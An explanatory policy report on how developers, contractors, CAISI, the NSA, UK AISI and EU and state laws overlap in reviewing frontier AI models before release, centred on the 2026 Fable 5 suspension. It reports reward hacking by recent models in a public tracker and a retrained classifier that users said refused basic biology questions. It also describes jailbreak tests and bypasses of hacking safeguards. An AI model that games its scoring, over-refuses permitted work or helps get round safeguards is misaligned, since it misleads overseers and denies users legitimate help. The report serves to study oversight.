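# Overlapping Review of Frontier AI Models Before Release

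## Who reviews frontier models before release, and what each can do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The usual examples are the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before a developer releases such a model, people other than its builders may examine it for dangers in a pre-release review. They check whether it can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether users can get around its safeguards.

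By December 2026 a leading American model could be reviewed before release by the developer's safety staff, hired testers, a centre in the US Commerce Department, an American intelligence agency and a British government institute. European and state laws add paperwork and, in some cases, powers to act later. When two or more of these bodies examine the same model for the same or closely related risks, their reviews overlap. A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, but it may also repeat the first one's work at the developer's expense or make the first one less careful. The outcome depends on factors such as what each body tests, when it gets the model, and what it can do about a bad result.

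"Before release" is also ambiguous, because models are often released in stages. It could mean before selected partners get the model or before the public does, and those dates can be months apart. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos would go first to selected partners, who could use it to strengthen their defences against cyberattack before it became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 2 June the company added another 150 organisations to that group (Fortune, 2026).

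### What a review consists of

A review starts with the developer giving reviewers a way to run the model, usually over an ordinary connection to the developer's servers. Good access includes a version without the usual refusals and filters, so that testers can measure the model's abilities as well as its refusals. It may also include the model's written reasoning and the developer's own test results. A review by a team that has only a three-day login to the customer version is much weaker.

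Next, in capability tests, testers set the model tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, breaking into a simulated company network or correcting a laboratory procedure, and compare its performance with a threshold or with what a human expert can do. These tests have become harder to run well because models now use tools, write and execute code and keep track of long conversations, so a danger may not show up in the answer to any single question. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes this problem at some length.

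Next, reviewers attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. People or programs try misleading instructions, role-play and repetition to get the model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that the common measures, single prompts and refusal rates, can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. This matters for overlap because five reviewers who all rely on single prompts will miss the same problems.

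The reviewers then write a report for the developer, and sometimes for a government. After reading it, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter, limit who gets access, postpone the release or go ahead regardless. Most of the safety benefit comes from the developer's response, so timing matters a lot. Even an excellent report will probably not change the launch if it arrives the evening before.

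### Advice or veto, order, and duplication

Most reviewers give advice, but a few have a veto, meaning the power to stop or delay a release. A veto can be based in law or exist only in practice, as when a developer holds back a model to avoid antagonizing a government that buys its products and regulates its business. Vetoes that exist only in practice are hard for outsiders to detect because both the developer and the government can describe the delay as voluntary.

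Reviews can also run in sequence or in parallel. If three reviews take 10, 20 and 30 days, they take 60 days in sequence and 30 in parallel. In a sequence, each later reviewer can read the previous report and test whether the developer's fix worked, while reviewers who work in parallel all examine the same unfixed version.

The most important distinction is between duplicate and complementary reviews. Two reviews are duplicates if they test the same risk by the same method, such as when two agencies ask the same model the same biology questions. They are complementary if they test different risks or use different methods. For example, one team might test a model's knowledge of pathogens while another looks for prompts that get it to answer questions it would normally refuse. Their work overlaps because both teams are concerned with biological weapons, but each can find things the other cannot.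 Most real pairs of reviews fall between duplicate and complementary, and outsiders can tell where only if the reviewers disclose their methods.

### The review bodies as of December 2026

| Body | Risks examined | Timing | Legal force | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Those in the developer's safety policy, usually cyber, biological and chemical misuse and loss of control | During training, before release and after | Developer controls the release | In part |
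| Hired or embedded evaluators | Whatever the agreement with the developer covers | Before release; during training too if embedded | Advice | Only where the agreement allows |
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Cyber, biological, chemical | Before and after release | Advice, under voluntary agreements | CAISI has stopped publishing |
| NSA-led process (Executive Order 14409) | Advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary; the order creates no licence | No; the benchmark is classified |
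| UK AISI | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, safeguards, loss of control | Before release, if the developer grants access | Advice | Some |
| EU AI Office | "Systemic" risks, including all of the above | Developer's duties begin by market entry; official evaluations mostly come later | Binding; the Commission can order restriction or recall in the EU | Mostly not |
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Chiefly catastrophic risks | California: a report by the time of release, incident reports after; New York: from 1 January 2027 | Binding audit and transparency duties | Developers publish some documents |
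| Auditor and board committee (White House Accord) | Whether the developer's controls work | Continuing; first dates are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Voluntary | Reports go to the board |

The first five rows describe people who test a model before its release, and of these only the developer has a formal right to hold the model back. The other three rows cover documents, controls and powers that apply mostly at or after release.

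The table also shows that the reviews overlap most on hacking, which all five testers examine. All but the NSA, whose process covers only cyber capabilities, also examine biological and chemical weapons. The developer and UK AISI regularly examine loss of control, the danger that a model acts outside its operators' instructions, and hired evaluators do so if someone pays them to. A model that deceives its operators might therefore have only two testers looking for that behavior.

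**The developer and its contractors.** The developer has the model first and knows it best. Business Standard reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review under its Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, and that Google DeepMind pairs automated tests with red-teaming by specialist staff. In-house testing counts as a review only if the testers did not build the model, and outsiders cannot easily judge how separate two teams in one company are.

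Hired evaluators are more separate from the developer, though the developer pays them. On 1 December, Gray Swan, a testing company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia (Gray Swan, 2026). Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over them, "unlike its private evaluations conducted for AI labs". The source is a press release and should be read with caution, but the contrast implies that customers have some say over what is published from private evaluations, which is where pre-release testing happens. The public tracker covers models that customers can already use. One early test measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Five recent models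 from Anthropic and OpenAI did this at rates between 0.7% and 9.5%.

Embedded evaluators, a newer idea, are outsiders who work inside the developer with standing access, whereas an ordinary contractor might get a short window before launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the practice without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator could watch a model change during training and check whether the developer ran its tests the way it later described them. But someone who sits with a company's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions, and depends on them for continued access. Agreeing to let evaluators in also doesn't commit a developer to following their recommendations.

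**CAISI.** The Commerce Department's testing centre changed its name in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most people still know it as CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to be industry's main contact in the US government for testing.

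Five developers have such agreements. The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow evaluations before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five.

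CAISI is weaker in practice than on paper, where it looks like the obvious centre of the system. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that in November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials, the only sources for this claim, told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The halt in publishing is on record, since members of Congress began asking about it in August. It directly affects overlapping review, because other reviewers who cannot read CAISI's findings have to redo the work or guess.

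**UK AISI.** The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement with developers and has no power to demand a model. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test with its American counterpart from when both bodies still had "Safety Institute" in their names. More recently, the institute's access has looked less secure. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. For Anthropic, it was the second refusal in a month. The institute's entry in the table therefore applies only to models that developers agree to let it test.

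**The EU and the American states.** The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. The Commission can evaluate models itself and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them from the EU market. This is the strongest formal power of any outside body in the table, but it applies mostly to models already on sale, so it is not a pre-release veto.

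California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. No state official examines the model before release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a similar law. Counting these laws as three more reviews would greatly overstate how much review models receive, but they may improve pre-release reviews indirectly, because a developer that must describe its testing in public has a reason to do some.

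### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Press accounts have often been unclear about what it does, so it is worth reading the relevant part, section 3, directly.

Three departments share the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber-defence agency, CISA). The order gave them 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The process does not cover biological or chemical risks.

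The Director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It is not entirely clear what "such a determination" refers to, because the sentence before it is about setting the threshold. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean that the director sets the standard and then decides which models meet it. She objects that no expert outside the process can catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE act as independent assessors. If her reading is right, the American system has too little overlap at the designation stage.

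The same departments had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things. It can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, with operators of critical infrastructure in mind. A draft of the order had set the access period at 90 days.

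Under the text of the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. With a staged release like that of Mythos, the government's window could therefore close long before the public gets access. An AFP story in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, described the period as the 30 days before *public* release, and many people remember the order that way. The order also says "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered a week would still be within its terms.

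Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, which makes the NSA-led process legally advisory. It may not be purely advisory in practice, because section 5 leaves each agency's other legal powers unchanged. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities (Fable 5). A developer deciding whether to submit a model voluntarily would presumably consider that.

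The order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI holds the existing agreements with developers. Its parent, NIST, has a consulting role through the Secretary of Commerce, and officials have since disagreed over what part CAISI should play. As a result, two American bodies test for hacking ability, CAISI with unclassified methods and the NSA with classified ones. Nobody without a clearance can tell whether these reviews duplicate or complement each other. The NSA may know about real attacks that no public benchmark contains, in which case its tests add a lot, or its benchmark may be much the same as CAISI's.

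The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In late August the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies either, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates urged the president on 9 September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished a day later, according to CBS News (2026).

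One detail that got out is that the process exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The commercial argument for the exemption is that American developers have to compete with Chinese ones that give away strong open models. From a safety point of view the exemption is odd, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, which makes a check before release more valuable. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made a different complaint. He wrote that a voluntary process covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, as quoted in The Standard.

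The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that the scheme could leave gaps if developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find anything. The exemption for open models has already narrowed the scheme. Because the threshold is classified and the list of participants is secret, the public has little means of checking for other gaps.

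### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, it has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to outside systems;
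- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as a continued policy of self-regulation, which seems accurate.

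CAISI and the NSA test what a model can do, while the Accord's auditor checks whether the company's controls would detect and respond to dangerous behavior by the model. A company could therefore pass the audit with a very dangerous model or fail it with a harmless one, depending on its controls. So the audit should mostly complement the government tests, unless the companies choose an auditor that already tests their models and let it reuse that work. The wording "auditor or evaluator" seems to permit this.

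The Accord also covers a different set of developers. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft are the five that have agreed to CAISI testing. All but Microsoft have also signed the Accord, as have Meta and Nvidia.

For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed deadlines for "four central goals", according to a Semafor report reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* summarises the White House statement, which gives two dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim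 to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These are deadlines for setup, and neither is tied to a particular model's release. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. It could therefore meet every Accord deadline and still release a model in January 2027 before any audit is finished.

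## How overlapping reviews affected Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and British testing

Between June and October 2026, several of these bodies dealt with the same few models at almost the same time and interfered with each other's work. The US government forced Anthropic's newest model off the market three days after its launch. That summer it also had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 and told its own testing centre to stop publishing. In September it reportedly asked developers to keep new models from the British until American testers had finished. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials or from Anthropic, which had a large financial interest in how people understood the affair.

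### Who tested Fable 5 before launch

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme for selected organisations, and Fable 5 went to everyone. Because the underlying model is the same, only safeguards prevented ordinary Fable users from using Mythos's hacking ability. The main safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation and blocks requests that look like hacking. In most of Anthropic's products, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, then answers the blocked requests.

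The safety of the public release therefore depended on how hard it was to get round, or "jailbreak", the classifier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own staff as testers, and puts their combined effort at thousands of hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published at launch, gives results for most of these testers, including two hired testing firms, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs.

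| Tester | What it attacked | Result by launch |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable's final cyber safeguards | Partial bypass within hours, extended over about two more days; long tasks not reliably completed; testing unfinished |
| Gray Swan public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts; two bypasses, each good for one task |
| Gray Swan private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no success |
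| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that worked on a Firefox flaw, plus some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours, no success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| US government | Not itemised | Not published |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. This is good evidence, but it has gaps. The bounty hunters had no direct programming access to the model and could not rewind a conversation after a block, though a real attacker might. The hired firms worked from example tasks that Anthropic wanted the classifier to stop, and mostly attacked a stand-in for Fable. Testers who all use the same list of plainly offensive tasks can all miss requests that look like ordinary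 defence, and a request of that sort caused the trouble in June.

UK AISI chose its own tests and partly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours. It cautioned that this speed did not measure the safeguards' strength, because it was adapting its methods to a new setting in a short time. Anthropic still published the finding in the system card on launch day, 9 June, so any American official who read it that day knew that a skilled team could partly bypass the safeguards and was still trying to get further.

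The American share of the testing is much less clear. The system card has headed sections for UK AISI's work but none for CAISI's, and Anthropic's statement refers only to "the US government". A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), claimed that Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and that the government had not objected. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays a different report, that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, The Washington Post found that the directive may have been ready before Fable came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites the same newspaper's reporting that the NSA was pushing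 for emergency export controls before the launch.

These accounts could all be true if one agency raised no objection while another was asking for a ban, and Anthropic heard only from the first. But as relayed, none of the accounts has a named source.

### The directive of 12 June

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, raised the initial concern. While testing the newly released Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit one.

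Amazon told Anthropic first, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that he worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. That part comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but it doesn't name the companies or describe their evidence.

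The two sides give different accounts of the next day. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays Politico's reporting, puts the effort at around 24 hours. Anthropic's side describes a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Perhaps Anthropic did not take what officials considered a day of persuasion as an ultimatum until that call.

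At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against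 a particular frontier model.

Jeffrey Kessler gave the best official account a month later, in July. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department handled that assessment and pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the directive, and said this kind of letter did not require their review.

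Kessler spoke on the record to Congress, so his account deserves more weight than anything from an unnamed source. But it leaves out the most useful fact, which is whether CAISI examined Amazon's bypass before the letter went out. CAISI would have had only about a day between Jassy's call and the letter to do so.

### A real catch or thin evidence

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. On 12 June it said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. By the end of the month it had more test results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

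Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic chose her to read the report and made the model comparisons itself, so neither her assessment nor the comparisons are independent. But anyone with the report could easily repeat the comparisons, so Anthropic would be taking a risk if it lied about them.

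The government seems to have been worried that someone could get past Fable's classifier and use the full abilities of Mythos, the most capable hacking model Anthropic had ever evaluated. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same bugs, because getting past its safeguards would not give anyone a model as capable as Mythos. If Amazon's staff could get something minor past Fable's classifier within two days of launch, somebody else might get something more dangerous past it. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained about Anthropic's attitude, and told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

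The main disagreement is over what a small bypass implies about the chance of a large one. Anthropic says it set the classifier to block many harmless requests close to the harmful ones, as a safety margin, and that Amazon had only reached requests within that margin. This design is reasonable, and the failed search for a universal jailbreak supports it. UK AISI's unfinished work is evidence against Anthropic's position, since its testers had gone from getting single answers to completing several steps of a simulated attack in about two days and thought they could go further.

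On the public evidence, "thin" is a fair description of the case against Amazon's specific bypass. The broader worry about Fable's safeguards was better founded, but it was not new on 12 June, because UK AISI had already found partial bypasses. An official who had AISI's results would have seen that Amazon's report described a familiar kind of problem. That official might have done nothing, or might have objected before 9 June, when stopping the launch would have been far less disruptive than recalling a model already in use.

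The government may also have had less technical reasons to act. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* argues that political pressure on the company can't be ruled out, and that Anthropic invited trouble by advertising how dangerous its model was. It notes that Anthropic launched the model before the review process in the June executive order existed. Nobody outside the government can tell how much each factor mattered without seeing the evaluation that Kessler described.

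### The terms on which Fable came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office took part in the talks, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), and Lutnick dialled in from the G7 summit in France. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

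Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account of the dispute, reports that users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

According to press accounts in June, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. If so, they settled for much less. As part of the deal, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, have its own staff work alongside them, supply computing power and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June cites such commitments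 as the basis for lifting the controls. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right about the old ones, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards on a model that the government had just forced off the market. Anthropic does not say when CAISI reached this view. If it was before 12 June, Lutnick either overrode his own department's experts or never asked them. If it was afterwards, the experts did the review that the directive should have waited for.

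Customers lost access to Fable 5 for about eighteen days. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool that might be calling the model. The public gained a tighter classifier against one technique, but according to Anthropic's tests, much weaker models can produce the same results without that technique.

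There may also be a common scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparisons hold up.

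### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, the company announced that it had delayed the full public launch at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners got the model at first. OpenAI shared their details with the authorities, according to a Reuters report relayed in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, and the government approved customers individually. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

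The GPT-5.6 review went much better than Fable 5's. The government intervened before the public had the model, so no customer lost a working service, and public release came 13 days after the announcement. Releasing the model to a few known users first also limits the damage if reviewers find a problem late.

Approving customers, however, only determines who may have the model, and doesn't test what it can do. Thomas and colleagues, Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and TechRadar all report the request without linking it to any test result. The government may have examined the model seriously during that time and found nothing that justified a longer delay. It is equally possible that the government had no particular concern and that OpenAI, having just seen what happened to Anthropic, agreed to whatever it was asked. The results of any tests run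 in those 13 days would distinguish between these explanations.

The White House offices knew who the customers were, and OpenAI knew how its model had performed in the company's own tests. CAISI could have tested the model under its existing agreement. During the dispute over Fable, Anthropic had publicly claimed on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could already do what Amazon had got Fable to do. This gave anyone reviewing GPT-5.5's successor an obvious reason to check the claim, but the public record does not show whether anyone did.

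Officials had begun reviewing partner lists before the GPT-5.6 release. In the spring, the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that were to get the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other outlets named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

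Later press reports went further, claiming that developers now need government approval for their lists of early partners. An official denied this. The June order only allows developers to work with the government on choosing partners, so the official may be right about the rules. The reports may still be right about what happens in practice, because after the events of 12 June, companies will probably submit their lists and wait for an answer even though no rule requires it. Outsiders cannot check, because they do not see the lists or learn whom the government turned down.

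A refusal first hurts the organisation left off the list, which has to defend its networks without a tool that its competitors have. The developers also dislike the arrangement. By late June, Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### CAISI and the NSA

Some government officials reportedly complained that the June order had given a new group work that CAISI already did. The complaint was fair, at least about hacking tests. Other officials reportedly wanted the traditional security agencies to handle national security work on AI. Days after the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to reports summarised in *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

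During the Fable affair, CAISI still did much of the visible technical work. It joined the June talks and tested the safeguards. When Congress asked in July who assesses models for the Commerce Department, Kessler named CAISI.

The NSA probably knew things about Mythos that CAISI did not. The Miami Herald relays a Financial Times report that the agency was already using Mythos for offensive cyberattacks. If so, it had seen the model work against real targets, which no simulated network can fully reproduce. CAISI had measured the safeguards. Judging the risk from Fable requires knowing both how much harm the model could do with its safeguards bypassed and how likely a bypass is. Kessler's statement that there was no interagency review suggests that nobody formally combined the two agencies' knowledge before the letter went out, though officials may have talked privately.

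On a generous reading, the NSA reviewed the model later, with secret knowledge, and saw a danger that the unclassified testers had underrated. But the agency may also have wanted control over a tool it was using itself, and Amazon's report may have given it a convenient opportunity. The evidence that would show which explanation is right is classified.

There is a decent argument for keeping some evaluations private, because attackers can use a detailed report to choose a model and find weaknesses in its safeguards. But the halt had a clear downside in June. CAISI's opinion of Fable's safeguards was probably the most relevant expert judgement in the dispute, and the public knows it only from one sentence in a blog post by the company under review. A short CAISI report published at launch could have either embarrassed Anthropic or protected it, depending on what CAISI had found.

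### Testing order in Washington and London

UK AISI had been getting models early. It received partly finished versions of Mythos 5 to test for hacking ability, and the launch version of Fable's safeguards to attack. Anthropic also used the institute's tests for Claude Opus 5, released in July. In September 2026, press reports said the US had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American testing was done. In October, a British minister said the institute had been given access.

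The request to wait and the statement that access was given can both be true, because the request was not a ban and the institute could have received a model after the Americans had finished with it. The dispute is about who went first. The statement does not establish that, or whether the developers had complied with the request in September or ignored it.

The American side understandably wants to go first. If a model can break into networks in new ways, the government would want to know before any foreign institution does, even a friendly one. The row over Anthropic's foreign partners shows how sensitive the security agencies had become about this.

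UK AISI had too little time with Fable 5's safeguards, and was still working on them at launch. If it had waited for an American review to end, it would probably have started around the day the model went on sale, and the system card would not have included its partial bypass. The US government would also have lost a free second opinion from a better-funded institute before release.

As the second reviewers, the British could learn from the American tests only through whatever results the Americans chose to share privately. Neither government has disclosed how much the Americans share.

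## How much a second or third review adds to detection

The standard argument for having several reviewers comes from the American political scientist Martin Landau. He published *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* in 1969, when most government reformers saw two agencies doing the same job as waste and wanted to merge them. Landau borrowed the engineering principle that unreliable parts can make a more reliable whole. If a car has two separate brake circuits and each fails once in a thousand journeys, both fail on the same journey about once in a million. Landau thought the American constitution worked in much the same way, with two chambers of Congress, courts that can overturn laws, and states with powers of their own.

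The brake calculation only works if the circuits fail independently. If both draw fluid from one reservoir and it leaks, the driver has no brakes, and a third circuit fed from that reservoir wouldn't help. Landau accepted this condition and did not defend every duplicate office. The condition is hard to meet in AI testing, because reviewers of the same model often use the same tools and depend on the same company for access.

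### Three reviewers who err independently

Suppose that n reviewers examine a model and any one of them can stop its release. Reviewer i catches a dangerous model with probability dᵢ and misses it with probability 1 − dᵢ. If the reviewers err independently, multiplying their chances of a miss gives the chance that they all miss. The chance that at least one of them catches the danger is therefore

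detection = 1 − Π(1 − dᵢ)

where Π means "multiply these terms together for every reviewer". False alarms follow the same rule. If fᵢ is the chance that reviewer i wrongly stops a safe model, the chance that somebody does so is 1 − Π(1 − fᵢ).

If each reviewer catches a dangerous model 60% of the time and wrongly stops a safe one 10% of the time, a second reviewer raises detection from 60% to 84%, and a third raises it to 93.6%. False alarms rise from 10% to 19% and then to 27.1%. The third reviewer adds much less detection than the second, but almost as many false alarms.

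These numbers are invented. Nobody knows what share of dangerous AI models a real reviewer detects, because measuring it would require a set of models that everyone already agreed were dangerous.

The false alarms look worse once we allow for how rare dangerous models probably are. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, and the results depend heavily on how many reviewers it takes to stop a release:

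| Rule for stopping a release | Detection | False alarms | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Share of stops justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 27.1% | 47 | 257 | 15% |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 32 | 27 | 55% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.1% | 11 | 1 | 92% |

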